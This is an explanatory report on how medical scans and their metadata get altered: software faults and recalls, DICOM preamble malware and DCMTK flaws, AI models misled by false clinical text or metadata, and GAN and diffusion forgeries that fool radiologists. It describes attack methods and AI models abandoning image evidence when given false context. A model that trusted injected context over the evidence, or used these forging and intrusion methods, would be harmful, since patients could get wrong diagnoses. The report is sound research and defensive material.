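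A second recall involved length measurements in the viewer of InteleShare, Intelerad's image-sharing product. According to the company's urgent safety notice of 18 November, *Avis urgent de sécurité* (2025), the length tool could give wrong values when a user had rebuilt a scan in several planes and then rotated one of them by hand. The affected software dated from August 2024, more than a year before the notice. Intelerad told users not to measure after rotating a plane and updated its servers within three days. This notice also gives neither the size of the error nor a count of patients.

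Neither fault required a false field in a file. Someone who compared the stored files with the scanner's originals would have found them identical, even though the radiologist read a wrong number off the screen. Checking the files alone therefore can't guarantee that the measurement on the screen is correct.

### Changes that hospitals make on purpose

Staff routinely edit metadata to correct a misspelt name, merge two records that belong to one person, or replace the temporary name that an emergency department gave an unconscious patient. These edits can also go wrong. According to Health Canada's recall notice *IntelePACS®*, changing a study in the archive's case editor could permanently erase the text in the "Relevant Clinical Info" field.

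Research requires much heavier editing. Before scans leave a hospital for a study, staff usually have to remove the patient's identity. The US National Cancer Institute's Early Detection Research Network (EDRN) requires sites to replace the record number with a study number, change the name to "ANONYMOUS" and mark the file as de-identified. Eichelberg and colleagues note that the DICOM standard's de-identification procedure covers about 350 fields. Some files hold identifying details in free-text comments or in the picture itself. A properly prepared research scan may therefore differ from the original in hundreds of places.

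Radiotherapy clinics change identifiers to make treatment more accurate. MRI scans from one session share an identifier for their position in space, so planning software treats them as already aligned. If the patient moved between scans, staff can't correct the alignment until they give one scan a new identifier. In *DICOM attribute manipulation tool*, Anderson and Bojechko (2025) present a free program for this, which clinics at two American universities use. It processes a 125-slice CT in about seven seconds and overwrites the original files. They wrote it partly because one commercial product also changes other fields, such as the creation date and time, when a user changes an identifier.

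Some of the changes are workarounds. In *DICOM header editing, between possibilities and regulatory bounds*, Kuehnel (2025) describes software that combines ultrasound with PET images but rejects images from SPECT, a related nuclear scan. Researchers relabelled SPECT files as PET to get round this. Kuehnel, who works in nuclear medicine at Jena University Hospital in Germany, warns that this may mean using a medical device in a way regulators have not approved. Fields also vanish or change by accident when files move between manufacturers' systems. Kuehnel says this happens frequently but gives no counts in the source, a letter to a journal. According to *DICOM datasets for reproducible neuroimaging research across manufacturers and software versions*, some archives alter every file they handle by renumbering private fields, adding their own or changing the compression.

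A difference between two copies of a file doesn't show whether the change was malicious. An invalid digital signature doesn't show this by itself either, because an authorised correction to a signed field invalidates the signature just as a forgery would.

### AI models that follow the text

A radiologist can notice when a label does not match the image. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether multimodal models can do the same. Most of these studies changed the clinical text that accompanies a scan and left the DICOM fields unchanged.

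Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, asked eight models whether chest X-rays were abnormal. They gave each model 1,000 X-rays, half of them normal, with text from each patient's record. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each got 83 per cent right. When the team replaced the text with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis, accuracy fell to 18 per cent for GPT-5 and 17 per cent for Gemini. When they instead kept the text and swapped in an X-ray with the opposite diagnosis, both models still gave the original answer almost every time, and 82 per cent of each model's answers matched the original diagnosis.

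Both models also scored 83 per cent when given the text without the X-ray. A program that ignored the image would therefore score about 17 per cent once the text pointed to the wrong answer, and the models scored almost exactly that. The text was, however, the better guide in this test, as GPT-5 scored only 67 per cent from the X-ray alone. Irrelevant text, such as old reports on a knee or a brain, had little effect on either model. Adding five such reports lowered their scores by two points or less.

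An earlier study by the same group, *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (2025), found that six open models depended markedly on text for both eye scans and chest X-rays. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues asked models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Four systems that did use the image still left about half of their correct answers unchanged when the team swapped in an X-ray with the opposite label.

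*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested ten models on a harder task, with twelve possible findings. For each of 240 X-rays, a radiologist chose a plausible wrong finding and rewrote the referral, the earlier report or a preliminary note to suggest it. Depending on which text the radiologist changed, between 46 and 78 per cent of answers that had been right from the image alone became wrong. These percentages rest on few cases, because the best model got only 36 per cent right from the image alone, and GPT-5.5 got 30 per cent, or about 73 X-rays. Accurate text also made some correct answers wrong, so part of the switching is unsteady guessing. The stronger evidence is that 75 per cent of the wrong answers produced by misleading text were the suggested finding, compared with 18 per cent for misleading pictures.

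Context can also help. An accurate preliminary note raised GPT-5.5's score from 30 to 71 per cent, but the team had taken the note from the final report, so it more or less contained the answer.

The most direct test of DICOM metadata is Avelar's *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* (2026). Lung screening compares CT series over time, so slices lost in transfer spoil the comparison. Avelar took 60 pairs of matching chest CT series and damaged one series in each pair by removing slices or shifting its coverage. The models received one front-on image from each series and a one-line summary that falsely described the pair as complete, and had to accept or reject the pair. A hospital's software might derive this kind of summary from the metadata.

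The result depended on when the models received the summary. The table gives the percentage of damaged pairs that each model rejected from the picture alone but then accepted. The aligned view showed both series on a shared scale, with missing parts in black. The native view stacked the series separately, each with its own position labels.

| Model and view | Summary with the picture | Summary after the model's answer | After the answer, with a warning | Good pairs wrongly rejected from the picture alone |
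|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-VL, aligned | 43 | 100 | 1 | 17 |
| Nemotron-3.5-VL, native | 97 | 100 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, aligned | 2 | 91 | 1 | 55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, native | 35 | 99 | 9 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, aligned | 0 | 21 | 0 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, native | 1 | 74 | 0 | 2 |

Haiku rejected so many good pairs (last column) that some of its correct rejections may have been luck. But Avelar found the same pattern after keeping only the cases in which a model had accepted the undamaged version of the pair.

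A neutral request to confirm the decision reversed none of 1,072 correct rejections, so pressure to reconsider doesn't explain the reversals. When the picture came after the false summary, it corrected 98 to 100 per cent of the errors the summary had caused in the two Claude models. The most recent input tended to determine the answer, whether or not it was true. A true summary also corrected nearly all of the models' mistaken rejections.

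Order matters because AI agents may look at a scan first and query the archive afterwards. When Avelar delivered the false summary as the result of such a query, it still reversed between 52 and 99 per cent of the correct rejections. The effect also appeared in 24 real, unedited pairs whose coverage differed, where Haiku reversed 21 of 23 correct rejections when the false summary followed its answer, and 5 of 23 when the summary was present from the start. The tests used a single picture from each series and an artificial summary, and they included no GPT or Gemini model.

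Avelar's warning told the model in one sentence that the summary might be wrong or corrupted and that it should trust the image. With it, Nemotron rejected 12 per cent of good pairs even when the summary was correct, up from none, and Haiku still followed a summary that falsely described good pairs as cut short. Restrepo and colleagues also told models to give the image priority over the text, but this made no meaningful difference. Poor skill with X-rays can't fully explain this, because GPT-5 would have scored about 67 per cent on the swapped cases if it had followed the instruction.

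## Hostile files and flaws in imaging software

Every DICOM file starts with a short area called the preamble, which viewers skip and neither radiologists nor AI models see. The standard leaves the preamble's content open so that two kinds of software can use the same file. Pathology laboratories, for example, can store a scan of a whole tissue slide in one file that works both as a DICOM image and as a TIFF, a common picture format.

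The same freedom lets an attacker hide a program in a scan. Ordinary programming flaws in viewers, archives and the toolkits they are built on are probably a bigger danger, because they can give an intruder control of the software that stores and displays scans.

### A scan that is also a program

In April 2019 the security company Cylera published work by its researcher Markel Picado Ortiz, who had made a file that was both a valid scan and a working Windows program. According to Cylera's *Weaponized Medical Images*, the patient's data stay intact and doctors can keep using the scan without noticing anything odd. The problem is listed as CVE-2019-11687 in a public catalogue of known software flaws.

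A scan file with a program hidden in it is dangerous to the computer, but the scan matches the scanner's original picture. The attack would become image tampering only if the program ran and then changed other files.

Opening the scan in a viewer does not start the program. Someone must run the file as a program, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2019-11687*. In a statement of 6 May, the committee that maintains the standard wrote that an attacker might trick a user into running the file, or that a second attacker who knew about the program and already had access to the file might start it (DICOM, 2019). In *DICOM Standard in Medical Devices*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA classed the flaw as one that requires local access.

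The trick is more useful for hiding than for getting in, because an intruder who can start programs on a hospital computer has already got past most of its defences. Medical images are a good hiding place because, according to NVD, hospitals often set their antivirus software to ignore them. Cleaning up is also awkward, according to Cylera, because deleting the infected file also deletes a patient's scan, and uploading it to an online virus-checking service discloses the patient's details. Cylera sells security products to hospitals and offered its own tools for the problem, but the difficulty is real.

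### The committee's reply

DICOM defended the preamble as useful for compatibility between older and newer devices. It advised hospitals to scan DICOM files for viruses as they would any other files, and to stop import stations from running programs off CDs and DVDs.

The committee then amended the standard. DICOM's *Part 10 Format security considerations* (2020) keeps the preamble but adds a warning and a list of optional safeguards. A product might confirm that the preamble is empty or holds known safe content, look for programs anywhere in the file, or wipe the preamble, which would break files that also serve as TIFFs. The only new requirement is that manufacturers describe in their product documentation what their software does about the preamble, so a hospital can find out whether an archive checks incoming files.

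The committee also argues that the problem is confined to stored files. Scanners, archives and viewers that use the traditional DICOM network commands do not transmit the preamble, according to *Security*, a page on the DICOM committee's website. A hostile file sent this way would therefore arrive without the part that makes it a program. This is consistent with Cylera's account, in which the hidden code spreads with the scans but stays inactive until a second malicious program repairs the file and runs it.

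DICOM's newer web services can exchange complete files, including the preamble, and the 2020 amendment extends the warning to them. Hospitals that share scans through web portals or cloud archives therefore can't assume that the transfer removes the preamble.

### The Linux version

The Windows program would not run on the many medical devices that use Linux. *ELFDICOM*, published by the security company Praetorian on 11 April 2025, extended the idea to those devices. The name combines DICOM with ELF, the standard format for Linux programs. As with the Windows version, someone has to run the file.

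*ELFDICOM* (2026), a later summary by Praetorian, concludes that there is no fix in the standard itself and that manufacturers must check or blank the preamble themselves. NVD lists only the 1995 to 2019b editions of the standard as affected, but newer ones are also unsafe, because DICOM (2024) still has the preamble and repeats the warning.

Both demonstrations were proofs of concept, and neither Cylera nor Praetorian describes an infected scan found in a hospital. Forescout, another security company, uncovered a real campaign in which a Chinese hacking group called Silver Fox abused Philips software for viewing DICOM images to install a backdoor, a hidden means of access, on victims' computers. The attackers did not need the preamble.

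### Why flaws in toolkits spread

DCMTK, a collection of software libraries and small programs from the German research institute OFFIS, is the most common of the free toolkits that manufacturers build into imaging products. Yaben and colleagues counted 3,979 open servers in January 2026. Of these, 1,477 (37 per cent) ran DCMTK and 511 ran dcm4che, the next most common toolkit.

A flaw in DCMTK therefore appears in many products at once. After the toolkit's maintainers release a corrected version, each manufacturer has to build it into its product, test it and send out an update, which the hospital then has to install. A delay at any step leaves the flaw in place, and the hospital may not know that its film printer contains DCMTK. Blue Goat Cyber's *OFFIS DCMTK Toolkit*, a guide from a consultancy for device manufacturers, points out that a warning about the toolkit applies to products that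 contain it, even if the warning does not name them.

Yaben and colleagues note that the latest releases of two free viewers, Horos and 3D Slicer, also use an older version of DCMTK, 3.6.7. That version has fixes for the serious flaws found in 2022 but not for those found in 2026.

### The 2022 flaw

CVE-2022-2120 is a flaw in DCMTK that lets an attacker write DICOM files into folders they choose, which could allow them to run programs on the machine. It affects every version before 3.6.7, according to *CVE-2022-2120* (2022) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

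Three and a half years later, Yaben and colleagues found 700 internet-facing servers running those older versions, nearly half of all the DCMTK servers they counted. They cite CVE-2022-2120 as the danger, but that flaw doesn't quite fit an exposed server because it affects the part of the toolkit that makes requests. The hospital's machine would have to contact a hostile server before an attacker could exploit it.

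A second flaw, CVE-2022-2119, is more relevant to the 700 servers. According to a customer notice from Canon Medical Systems, it has the same effect as the first flaw, but on the part of the DCMTK toolkit that answers requests. HealthITSecurity's *CISA Alerts Healthcare Sector to OFFIS DCMTK Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* reports that it also affects all versions before 3.6.7. The servers are still a serious concern, though a version number does not show whether a product uses the faulty component.

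### The 2026 flaws

NVD's *CVE-2026-5663*, which became public on 6 April 2026, describes a flaw in DCMTK's program for receiving scans. The flaw lets a remote attacker run commands on the receiving machine and affects versions up to 3.7.0.

According to the maintainers' record (DCMTK, 2026), the flaw matters only where an administrator has set the receiver to run a command whenever a scan arrives, for example to start a processing job. Yaben and colleagues treated all 420 servers they counted on version 3.6.9 as vulnerable, so their total of 1,551 servers with known remotely exploitable flaws is best read as an upper limit.

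In February 2024 the maintainers fixed the same kind of weakness in some of the receiver's inputs but missed others. A German security company, Machine Spirits, reported the rest on 21 February 2026.

Yaben and colleagues saw servers move to DCMTK 3.7 after the disclosure and took this as an encouraging reaction. But version 3.7.0 also has the flaw, which a separate patch fixes. Some of those servers may have run 3.7.0 with the patch, but a scan that reads only the version number would not show this.

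Suppliers of Linux also distribute DCMTK, and they treated the flaw as a low priority:

- Debian's *CVE-2026-5663* calls it a "minor issue". The page lists a corrected package for the development branches and marks the three older releases, including the stable one, as vulnerable.
- Debian (2026) shows that a maintainer had prepared a patched package for the stable release by June.
- Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-5663* marks five releases as "needs evaluation", so nobody had yet determined whether they needed a fix.

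Debian's rating is defensible because the flaw depends on an optional setting, but a hospital that uses the setting may not learn that it needs to act.

On 30 June, CISA published an advisory on five more flaws. Abhinav Agarwal, who found them, summarised their effects in *OFFIS DCMTK* (Agarwal, 2026), a post to a public security mailing list. One flaw could let a hostile server make a program that fetches scans from it create files outside the intended folder or erase the contents of existing ones. Two others let a stranger send repeated faulty connection requests until a server runs out of memory and stops. The last two affect the technologist's worklist: one can reveal entries that belong to another department, and the other can crash the worklist server.

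The first of the five comes closest to tampering because it could damage a stored file, but it reaches only existing folders that the program has permission to change. The crashes would instead disrupt care. According to Blue Goat Cyber, a failed image receiver delays diagnosis and a failed worklist server stops scheduled scans.

The maintainers acted quickly this time. Agarwal reported the flaws on 11 May, and they had the first fix ready a day later and the rest by 29 May. No official release yet included the fixes when CISA published its advisory a month later. Version 3.7.1 was out by 27 October, according to Blue Goat Cyber.

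The same guide tells manufacturers to update to "3.7.0 or later" because it assumes that only earlier versions have the flaws. Agarwal lists 3.7.0 as affected, and the dates support this, since 3.7.0 already existed in early April and the fixes date from May. If a manufacturer followed the guide and updated only to 3.7.0, its software would still have all five flaws.

On 25 June CISA published advisories on two shared tools other than DCMTK, the pynetdicom library and the OHIF web viewer, according to WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) CISA ICS Advisories, Additional Alerts, Updates, and Bulletins* (2026).

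### Security recalls in 2026

Flaws in finished products can lead to a recall. The FDA counts corrections as recalls, so a recalled viewer may stay in use while the manufacturer prepares an update. Class 2, the middle of the FDA's three recall classes, covers products that might cause temporary or reversible harm, or that are unlikely to cause serious harm.

The 2026 recalls of GE HealthCare and Intelerad products show what regulators mean by a security fault in imaging software, though two manufacturers don't represent the whole market. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Centricity Universal Viewer 6.0* (2026) covers version 6.0 of a GE program that displays scans, including mammograms, and a second FDA entry with the same title covers version 5.0. *FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall* (Iversen, 2026) reports the figures for version 7.0. *GE HealthCare recalls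 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability* (Iversen, 2026) and *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) cover the other two recalls, of a GE CT scanner and Intelerad's archive.

| Product | Start of recall | Class | Units | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centricity Universal Viewer 5.0 | 30 January 2026 | 2 | 40 | Intruder disrupts the system or manipulates data |
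| Centricity Universal Viewer 6.0 | 30 January 2026 | 2 | 797 | Same |
| Centricity Universal Viewer 7.0 | 30 January 2026 | 2 | 1,568 | Same |
| Revolution Apex CT | 26 March 2026 | 2 | 24 | Not stated; the flaw is in the login to a linked server |
| IntelePACS | Reported 9 November 2026 | 2 | Not stated | Intruder changes or deletes studies and locks out users |

The three Centricity entries add up to 2,405 units. The identifiers for version 5.0 include what look like customers' names, so a unit is probably one customer's installation, which may serve many workstations. The flaw may expose users' login details on the workstation. GE told hospitals they could keep using the viewer if they secured their workstations and managed logins through their central account directory. A GE spokesperson told Iversen that an attacker would need physical access to the workstation, and that the company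 had received no reports of unauthorised access to patient data.

The need for physical access is a barrier to a stranger on the internet, but a weaker one in a hospital, where many employees, contractors and visitors pass near workstations.

The same product family had two earlier security recalls. In October 2024 GE recalled the viewer's web version because an intruder might gain access and manipulate patient data, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0318-2025* (2024), a copy of the FDA record. In February 2025 it recalled the viewer and three related products because an outsider could identify service staff's login details. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1486-2025* (2025) gives the date, and California's health department, CDPH, also listed the recall. Three such recalls in 16 months suggest a persistent weakness in how the products handle access, though a company that looks harder for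 flaws will also report more of them.

The Revolution Apex recall is less alarming than it sounds. The flaw is in the login to AW Server, a separate GE system for processing scans, when a hospital connects it to the scanner through a particular subscription service. GE planned to switch off that login route until it had an update, and it knew of no injuries or unauthorised access to patient data. Its notice also told users to check measurements from 3D reconstructions against the original slices, which is good practice even if nobody has broken in.

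The IntelePACS recall is the most relevant to tampering because the flaw lets an attacker take over an administrator's session in the archive itself. Yesil reports that the attacker could then modify or delete study data, and that Intelerad told customers to restrict access while it developed a patch. The evidence is thin, because Yesil's short news piece does not give the number of installations or explain whether "study data" means the pictures, the labels or both.

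### From a flaw to an altered scan

None of the recalls or advisories in this section reports that anyone changed a patient's scan. Each describes something an intruder could do. An intruder with exposed login details can do only what that user is allowed to do, which for many viewer accounts is reading scans and adding notes. Replacing an image in the archive usually requires wider permissions. The intruder would also need a false image that convinces a radiologist, which a software flaw does not provide.

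What a later check could find also depends on which system the intruder controls. Someone who controls one viewer can change what that screen shows while the archive's copy stays correct, so a second radiologist at another workstation would see the true scan. A change in the archive reaches every reader, but it leaves an altered file that the hospital could compare with an older copy, if it has one.

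Software faults can pair images with the wrong patient without any intruder. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge OrthoPACS* (2026) covers five units of a workstation that may show thumbnails from the previous patient's study while another patient's is open. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1475-2026* describes a fault in the web version of GE's viewer that may show patient details that don't match the images. Neither is a security recall, so a hospital that finds a mismatch should consider a software fault before suspecting an attack.

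The manufacturers say they know of no misuse, which is some evidence that none has occurred, but weaker than it would be for a theft that leaves an obvious trail. If an intruder uses a stolen login or an administrator's open session, the archive's log attributes any changes to that employee, who is entitled to make them. The changes would look much like the routine corrections that archive staff make every day.

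## Adding and removing lesions with generative models

Forging a convincing scan by hand is slow because a tumour has to look right in every slice it crosses. Generative models, which learn from examples to produce new images or parts of images, can do it in a fraction of a second. Mirsky and colleagues presented CT-GAN, a method for altering lung scans, at the USENIX Security conference in August 2019. Their test of it is still the fullest evidence that an altered CT scan can fool radiologists.

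### Redrawing part of a scan

CT-GAN uses in-painting. The software blanks out a small block of the scan, and a trained model fills the gap with tissue that fits the surrounding anatomy. The rest of the scan does not change.

The model learns by filling gaps in real scans, while a second network learns to tell the filled-in blocks from the originals. The first network adjusts until its blocks are hard to distinguish from real ones. Two networks trained against each other in this way form a generative adversarial network, or GAN.

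The training examples determine what a network puts in the gap. Mirsky and colleagues trained one network on nodules, the rounded growths that may be lung cancer, so it fills any gap with a nodule. They trained another on tissue containing only tiny, harmless nodules, so it replaces a suspicious growth with healthy-looking lung.

The team also tested copying real nodules from one patient's scan into another's. They used a program to paste nodules into ten healthy scans, then mixed these with ten genuine scans of patients who had a single nodule. One of their radiologists, who knew that some of the 20 were fake, picked out all ten pasted scans in about two hours. Nodules often grow attached to an airway or to the wall of the lung. Pasting doesn't adapt a nodule to its new surroundings, so it may cut an airway short or leave edges that don't line up, and the nodule's grain differs from that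 of the scan around it. An in-painting model avoids these faults by taking the surrounding tissue into account.

The radiologist also marked three of the ten genuine scans as fake, so some of the suspicion was indiscriminate. The paper contrasts the failure of pasting with CT-GAN's near-perfect success rate, but that rate comes from radiologists who did not know about the tampering. Radiologists who did know still accepted about 60 per cent of the in-painted cancers as real, compared with none of the pasted ones. The difference is large, but the pasting result comes from only one radiologist.

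### Eighty scans read without a warning

Mirsky and colleagues recruited three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, and used a screening program that had won a $1 million lung cancer detection contest in 2017. In the main trial, the radiologists and the program each checked 80 complete chest CTs for nodules wider than 3 mm. The radiologists did not know the purpose of the experiment and spent about ten minutes on each scan.

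The team had altered 60 of the 80 scans. They added nodules averaging 14 mm across to 30 scans of healthy lungs. In another 30 scans, each with at least one nodule of 10 to 16 mm, they removed every nodule. The other 20 scans were genuine. The paper's table of results gives these counts by patient:

| Scans | Reading | Radiologist, 2 years | Radiologist, 5 years | Radiologist, 7 years | Screening program |
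|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 with cancer added | Cancer | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 with cancer removed | Clear | 28 | 27 | 26 | 26 |
| 10 genuine, with cancer | Cancer | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 genuine, without cancer | Clear | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The radiologists found cancer in 29 of 30 readings of genuine scans that showed it, but in only 9 of 90 readings after the team had removed it. They accepted the added cancers as real in 89 of 90 readings. They judged that a third of the patients with added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them needed follow-up. Afterwards, only one radiologist, who had five years' experience, mentioned anything odd, noting some noise in one scan where the team had removed a nodule.

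For the removals, the paper's table shows that the radiologists missed 81 of 90, or 90 per cent, but the introduction gives 94 per cent and the results section 95.8 per cent. The paper also describes the screening program as completely fooled, although the table shows that it caught 4 of the 30 removals.

The higher figures are consistent with each other. If the radiologists had missed 85 of the 90 removals and the program all 30, the rate would be 94 per cent for the radiologists and 95.8 per cent (115 of 120) for all four readers. The text and the table, which gives 89 per cent for all four, probably use different counts, perhaps from two stages of the analysis. The table deserves more weight because it breaks the results down by reader. On either count, the radiologists missed about nine removals in ten.

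### Twenty scans read after a warning

For the second trial, the team told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to mark fake nodules, real nodules and places where a nodule had been removed. The 20 new scans included five of each kind. The paper again gives two sets of figures. According to the introduction, the radiologists still misdiagnosed 60 per cent of the patients with added cancers and 87 per cent of those with removed ones, while the results section gives 70 and 90 per cent.

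The two pairs of figures, 60 and 87 per cent and 70 and 90 per cent, can come from the same readings. Three radiologists reading five scans of each kind make 15 readings per kind, and 9 and 13 wrong readings out of 15 are 60 and 87 per cent. If the screening program got all five scans of each kind wrong, counting it as a fourth reader gives 14 and 18 out of 20, or 70 and 90 per cent. The lower pair therefore probably describes the doctors alone.

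Before the warning, added cancers fooled the radiologists 99 per cent of the time. The warning helped a good deal with these but hardly at all with removals. This is to be expected, because an added nodule gives a suspicious reader something to examine, whereas a removal leaves ordinary-looking lung somewhere in a large scan. One radiologist noticed a pattern that revealed several of the fakes, so training might help further.

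Radiologists who suspect tampering can also doubt genuine scans. In the paper's trial, the warned readers correctly marked 2 of 30 removals and wrongly reported a removal in 5 of 23 places where nothing had changed. Half of the scans in the trial were fake. In a hospital where almost none are, radiologists who raised false alarms at that rate would mostly be questioning genuine scans. The warned readers also had little confidence in their judgements, and Mirsky and colleagues think a radiologist that unsure might not report a suspicion at all.

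With 15 readings behind each percentage, a single scan read differently would move the result by nearly seven points.

### What the radiologists lacked

Mirsky and colleagues argue that adding more radiologists would not have changed the outcome, because their three agreed closely with each other (0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But none of the three had more than seven years' experience, so their agreement doesn't show how a chest specialist with 20 years would have done. The radiologist with seven years caught the most removals, but the difference was four against two.

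The paper also shows brain tumours that the method added to head MRI scans, but the radiologists judged only lung nodules.

The most important gap in the reader study is that the radiologists had only the current scan. In practice, they often have an earlier scan of the same patient, and they would question a 14 mm nodule that was absent three months before or one that had disappeared without treatment. The paper reports that a version of the method could imitate a nodule's growth, but the reader study did not include it.

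Further tests can also expose an added nodule. A second scan would show a clean lung unless the intruder altered that scan too, and a biopsy, though invasive, would find no tumour. Mirsky and colleagues reply that some attackers need only frighten the patient, for example to make a political candidate withdraw from an election. Removing a cancer from a scan is more dangerous medically, because a clear scan gives the doctor no reason to order further tests while the cancer grows.

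The test had no biopsy results either. The scans came from a public collection in which radiologists had marked the nodules, so "cancer" here means a marked nodule, not a confirmed tumour. The team trained the forging networks on the same collection, so the networks might do worse on scans from a hospital with different scanners.

### Intercepting a scan in a working hospital

With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues ran a penetration test to find out whether an intruder could reach scans in transit. They waited one night until the cleaners opened the doors, found the CT scanner's room and took 30 seconds to install a small device between the scanner's workstation and the imaging network. They could then connect to the device wirelessly from a waiting room about 20 metres away.

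The team scanned a medical dummy, so that step exposed no patient data. The scanner sent one copy of the images unencrypted to an internal viewing service and another to the archive over TLS, a protocol that normally encrypts traffic. The device could read both. Within ten minutes it had also captured the usernames and passwords of more than 27 doctors and other staff, which were sent over the network in readable form.

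The team reported the weaknesses to the hospital and to the supplier of its archive software, which has more than 2,000 installations. The supplier confirmed that its customers do not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice", and said that some of the systems could not encrypt it. This suggests the hospital was typical, at least in 2019.

The test is stronger evidence about access than about alteration. The paper's abstract says that the team intercepted and manipulated scans in the hospital, but the detailed account describes only the interception and does not mention an altered copy arriving in the archive. It is also unclear whether an intruder could have altered the TLS traffic, even though it was readable. TLS 1.2, which the hospital used, has modes that check data for changes without encrypting it. If the hospital used one of those, an intruder could have read the archive's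 copy but not changed it unnoticed. The other copy, which was unencrypted, had no such protection.

The break-in and the reader study were separate experiments. The team never followed an altered scan from a hospital's scanner to a radiologist's report.

### Newer models and newer tests

Much of the later work uses diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Like GANs, they can fill in a blank region, and some general-purpose image models can now edit a picture from a plain-language request.

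The newest study, *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (November 2026), erased lesions from real medical images and asked leading multimodal models about them. The models detected 96 per cent of polyps (small growths, usually in the bowel) in the unedited images, and still reported 45 per cent of 83 polyps after they were erased. In four other groups of images, they reported between 46 and 71 per cent of the erased lesions.

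The reason is unclear. The erasure may have left traces, or the models may report lesions that are not there. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review from October 2026, cites a test in which an older model, GPT-4V, described findings absent from the image in 258 of 412 responses. The November study also showed 128 images to two trainee doctors, each with one year of experience. Their answers are a poor check on the quality of the erasures, because one reported a lesion in 16 of the 32 images that had never contained one, and the other in 7.

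Programs built for a single task seem easier to deceive by removing lesions, which fooled CT-GAN's screening program in 26 of 30 cases. The same holds for a mix of edits to breast images. Qianwei Zhou, Shandong Wu and colleagues used GANs to alter mammograms in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021). More than two-thirds of the fakes fooled their AI model, according to AuntMinnie's *Tampered medical images can fool both AI and radiologists*. But the newer models' errors offer a hospital little protection, because a model that reports a lesion nobody can see has not detected the tampering.

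Editing tools have become more reliable. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (October 2026) describes a program that adds or removes a named finding in a chest X-ray. The program made valid edits in 94.7 per cent of 1,200 insertions and 92.3 per cent of 1,200 removals. It did best at adding fluid around the lung (98.1 per cent) and worst at removing signs of a partly collapsed lung (87.5 per cent). Readers who did not know which program had made each edit accepted 224 of 240 from this one and 197 of 240 from an earlier editor, RadEdit. They judged whether each edit had worked and did not have to pick out edited X-rays from real ones, so these figures don't measure how often the edits would deceive a doctor.

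### Radiologists and edited X-rays in 2026

In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked radiologists to identify fake X-rays. They gave two general-purpose image models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, a normal chest X-ray and a description of a disease from another patient's report. Unlike the makers of CT-GAN, users of these models need no medical training data or skill in building models. Four radiologists with 4 to 20 years of experience then judged whether individual images were real or artificial.

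Radiologists recognised 34.0 per cent of the edited X-rays and wrongly called 7.6 per cent of the real ones artificial. When the models had worked from the description alone, the radiologists recognised 56.1 per cent. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) also reports that radiologists have trouble recognising wholly artificial X-rays. Edited X-rays are probably harder to recognise because the real image supplies believable ribs, grey tones and background texture, leaving the model less to generate.

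A collapsed lung was the hardest condition to fake, perhaps because its thin edge line is difficult to draw. The four radiologists agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, so one doctor's verdict on a single X-ray is weak evidence either way.

The radiologists did much better when they could compare images. Wang and colleagues paired each edited image that a reader had missed with a real X-ray showing the same disease, and asked the reader which was artificial. The readers chose correctly 79.1 per cent of the time for OpenAI's model and 84.4 per cent for Google's; guessing would have given 50 per cent. On the OpenAI images, the most experienced radiologist scored 98 per cent and the least experienced 61 per cent.

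In that comparison, the real X-ray came from a different patient. A hospital would more often have an earlier image of the same person, which should be a stronger check because these models appear to redraw the whole image. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, the OpenAI model's edits scored 0.68 against the original X-rays, and the Google model's scored 0.61. The added disease accounts for some of the difference. CT-GAN, by contrast, changed only a small block of the scan.

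The 34 per cent isn't directly comparable with CT-GAN's results. The radiologists in 2026 knew they were looking for artificial images, which made up 80 per cent of the set, and were given the name of the disease with each picture. They did not have to make a diagnosis, and nobody checked whether the added disease was medically correct. Doctors reading for disease, with no reason to suspect forgery, would probably have noticed fewer of the artificial images.

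There is less evidence on MRI. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, from May 2026, two neuroradiologists recognised 19.3 per cent of artificial MRI images as artificial and mistook 16.7 per cent of real ones for artificial, so they could hardly tell them apart. However, the software generated whole images from other scans of the same patients and did not add or remove tumours.

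In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) edited tumours in brain MRI and findings in chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. They used ten editing models to add lesions to 30,000 images and remove them from another 30,000. The changed area averaged about 4 per cent of the image in MRI and 6 per cent in chest X-rays. They built the collection to train detection software and did not test whether the edits would lead doctors to a wrong diagnosis. The collection shows that people can now make such edits by the tens of thousands, and that they no longer need CT-GAN's approach of training a separate network for each task.

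### The same edits in honest research

Most researchers who add or remove lesions are trying to improve diagnosis. Hospitals have few examples of many diseases and can't share patients' scans freely, so developers add artificial lesions to healthy images and train detection software on them. *The Role of Synthetic Data and Generative AI in Breast Imaging*, a 2025 review, traces such work on mammograms to 2020, when researchers added lesions to normal patches of breast tissue and removed them from abnormal ones. In *Impact of synthetic data on training a deep learning model*, a study also from 2025, researchers inserted simulated benign and malignant calcium deposits into the mammograms of 782 patients without suspicious findings.

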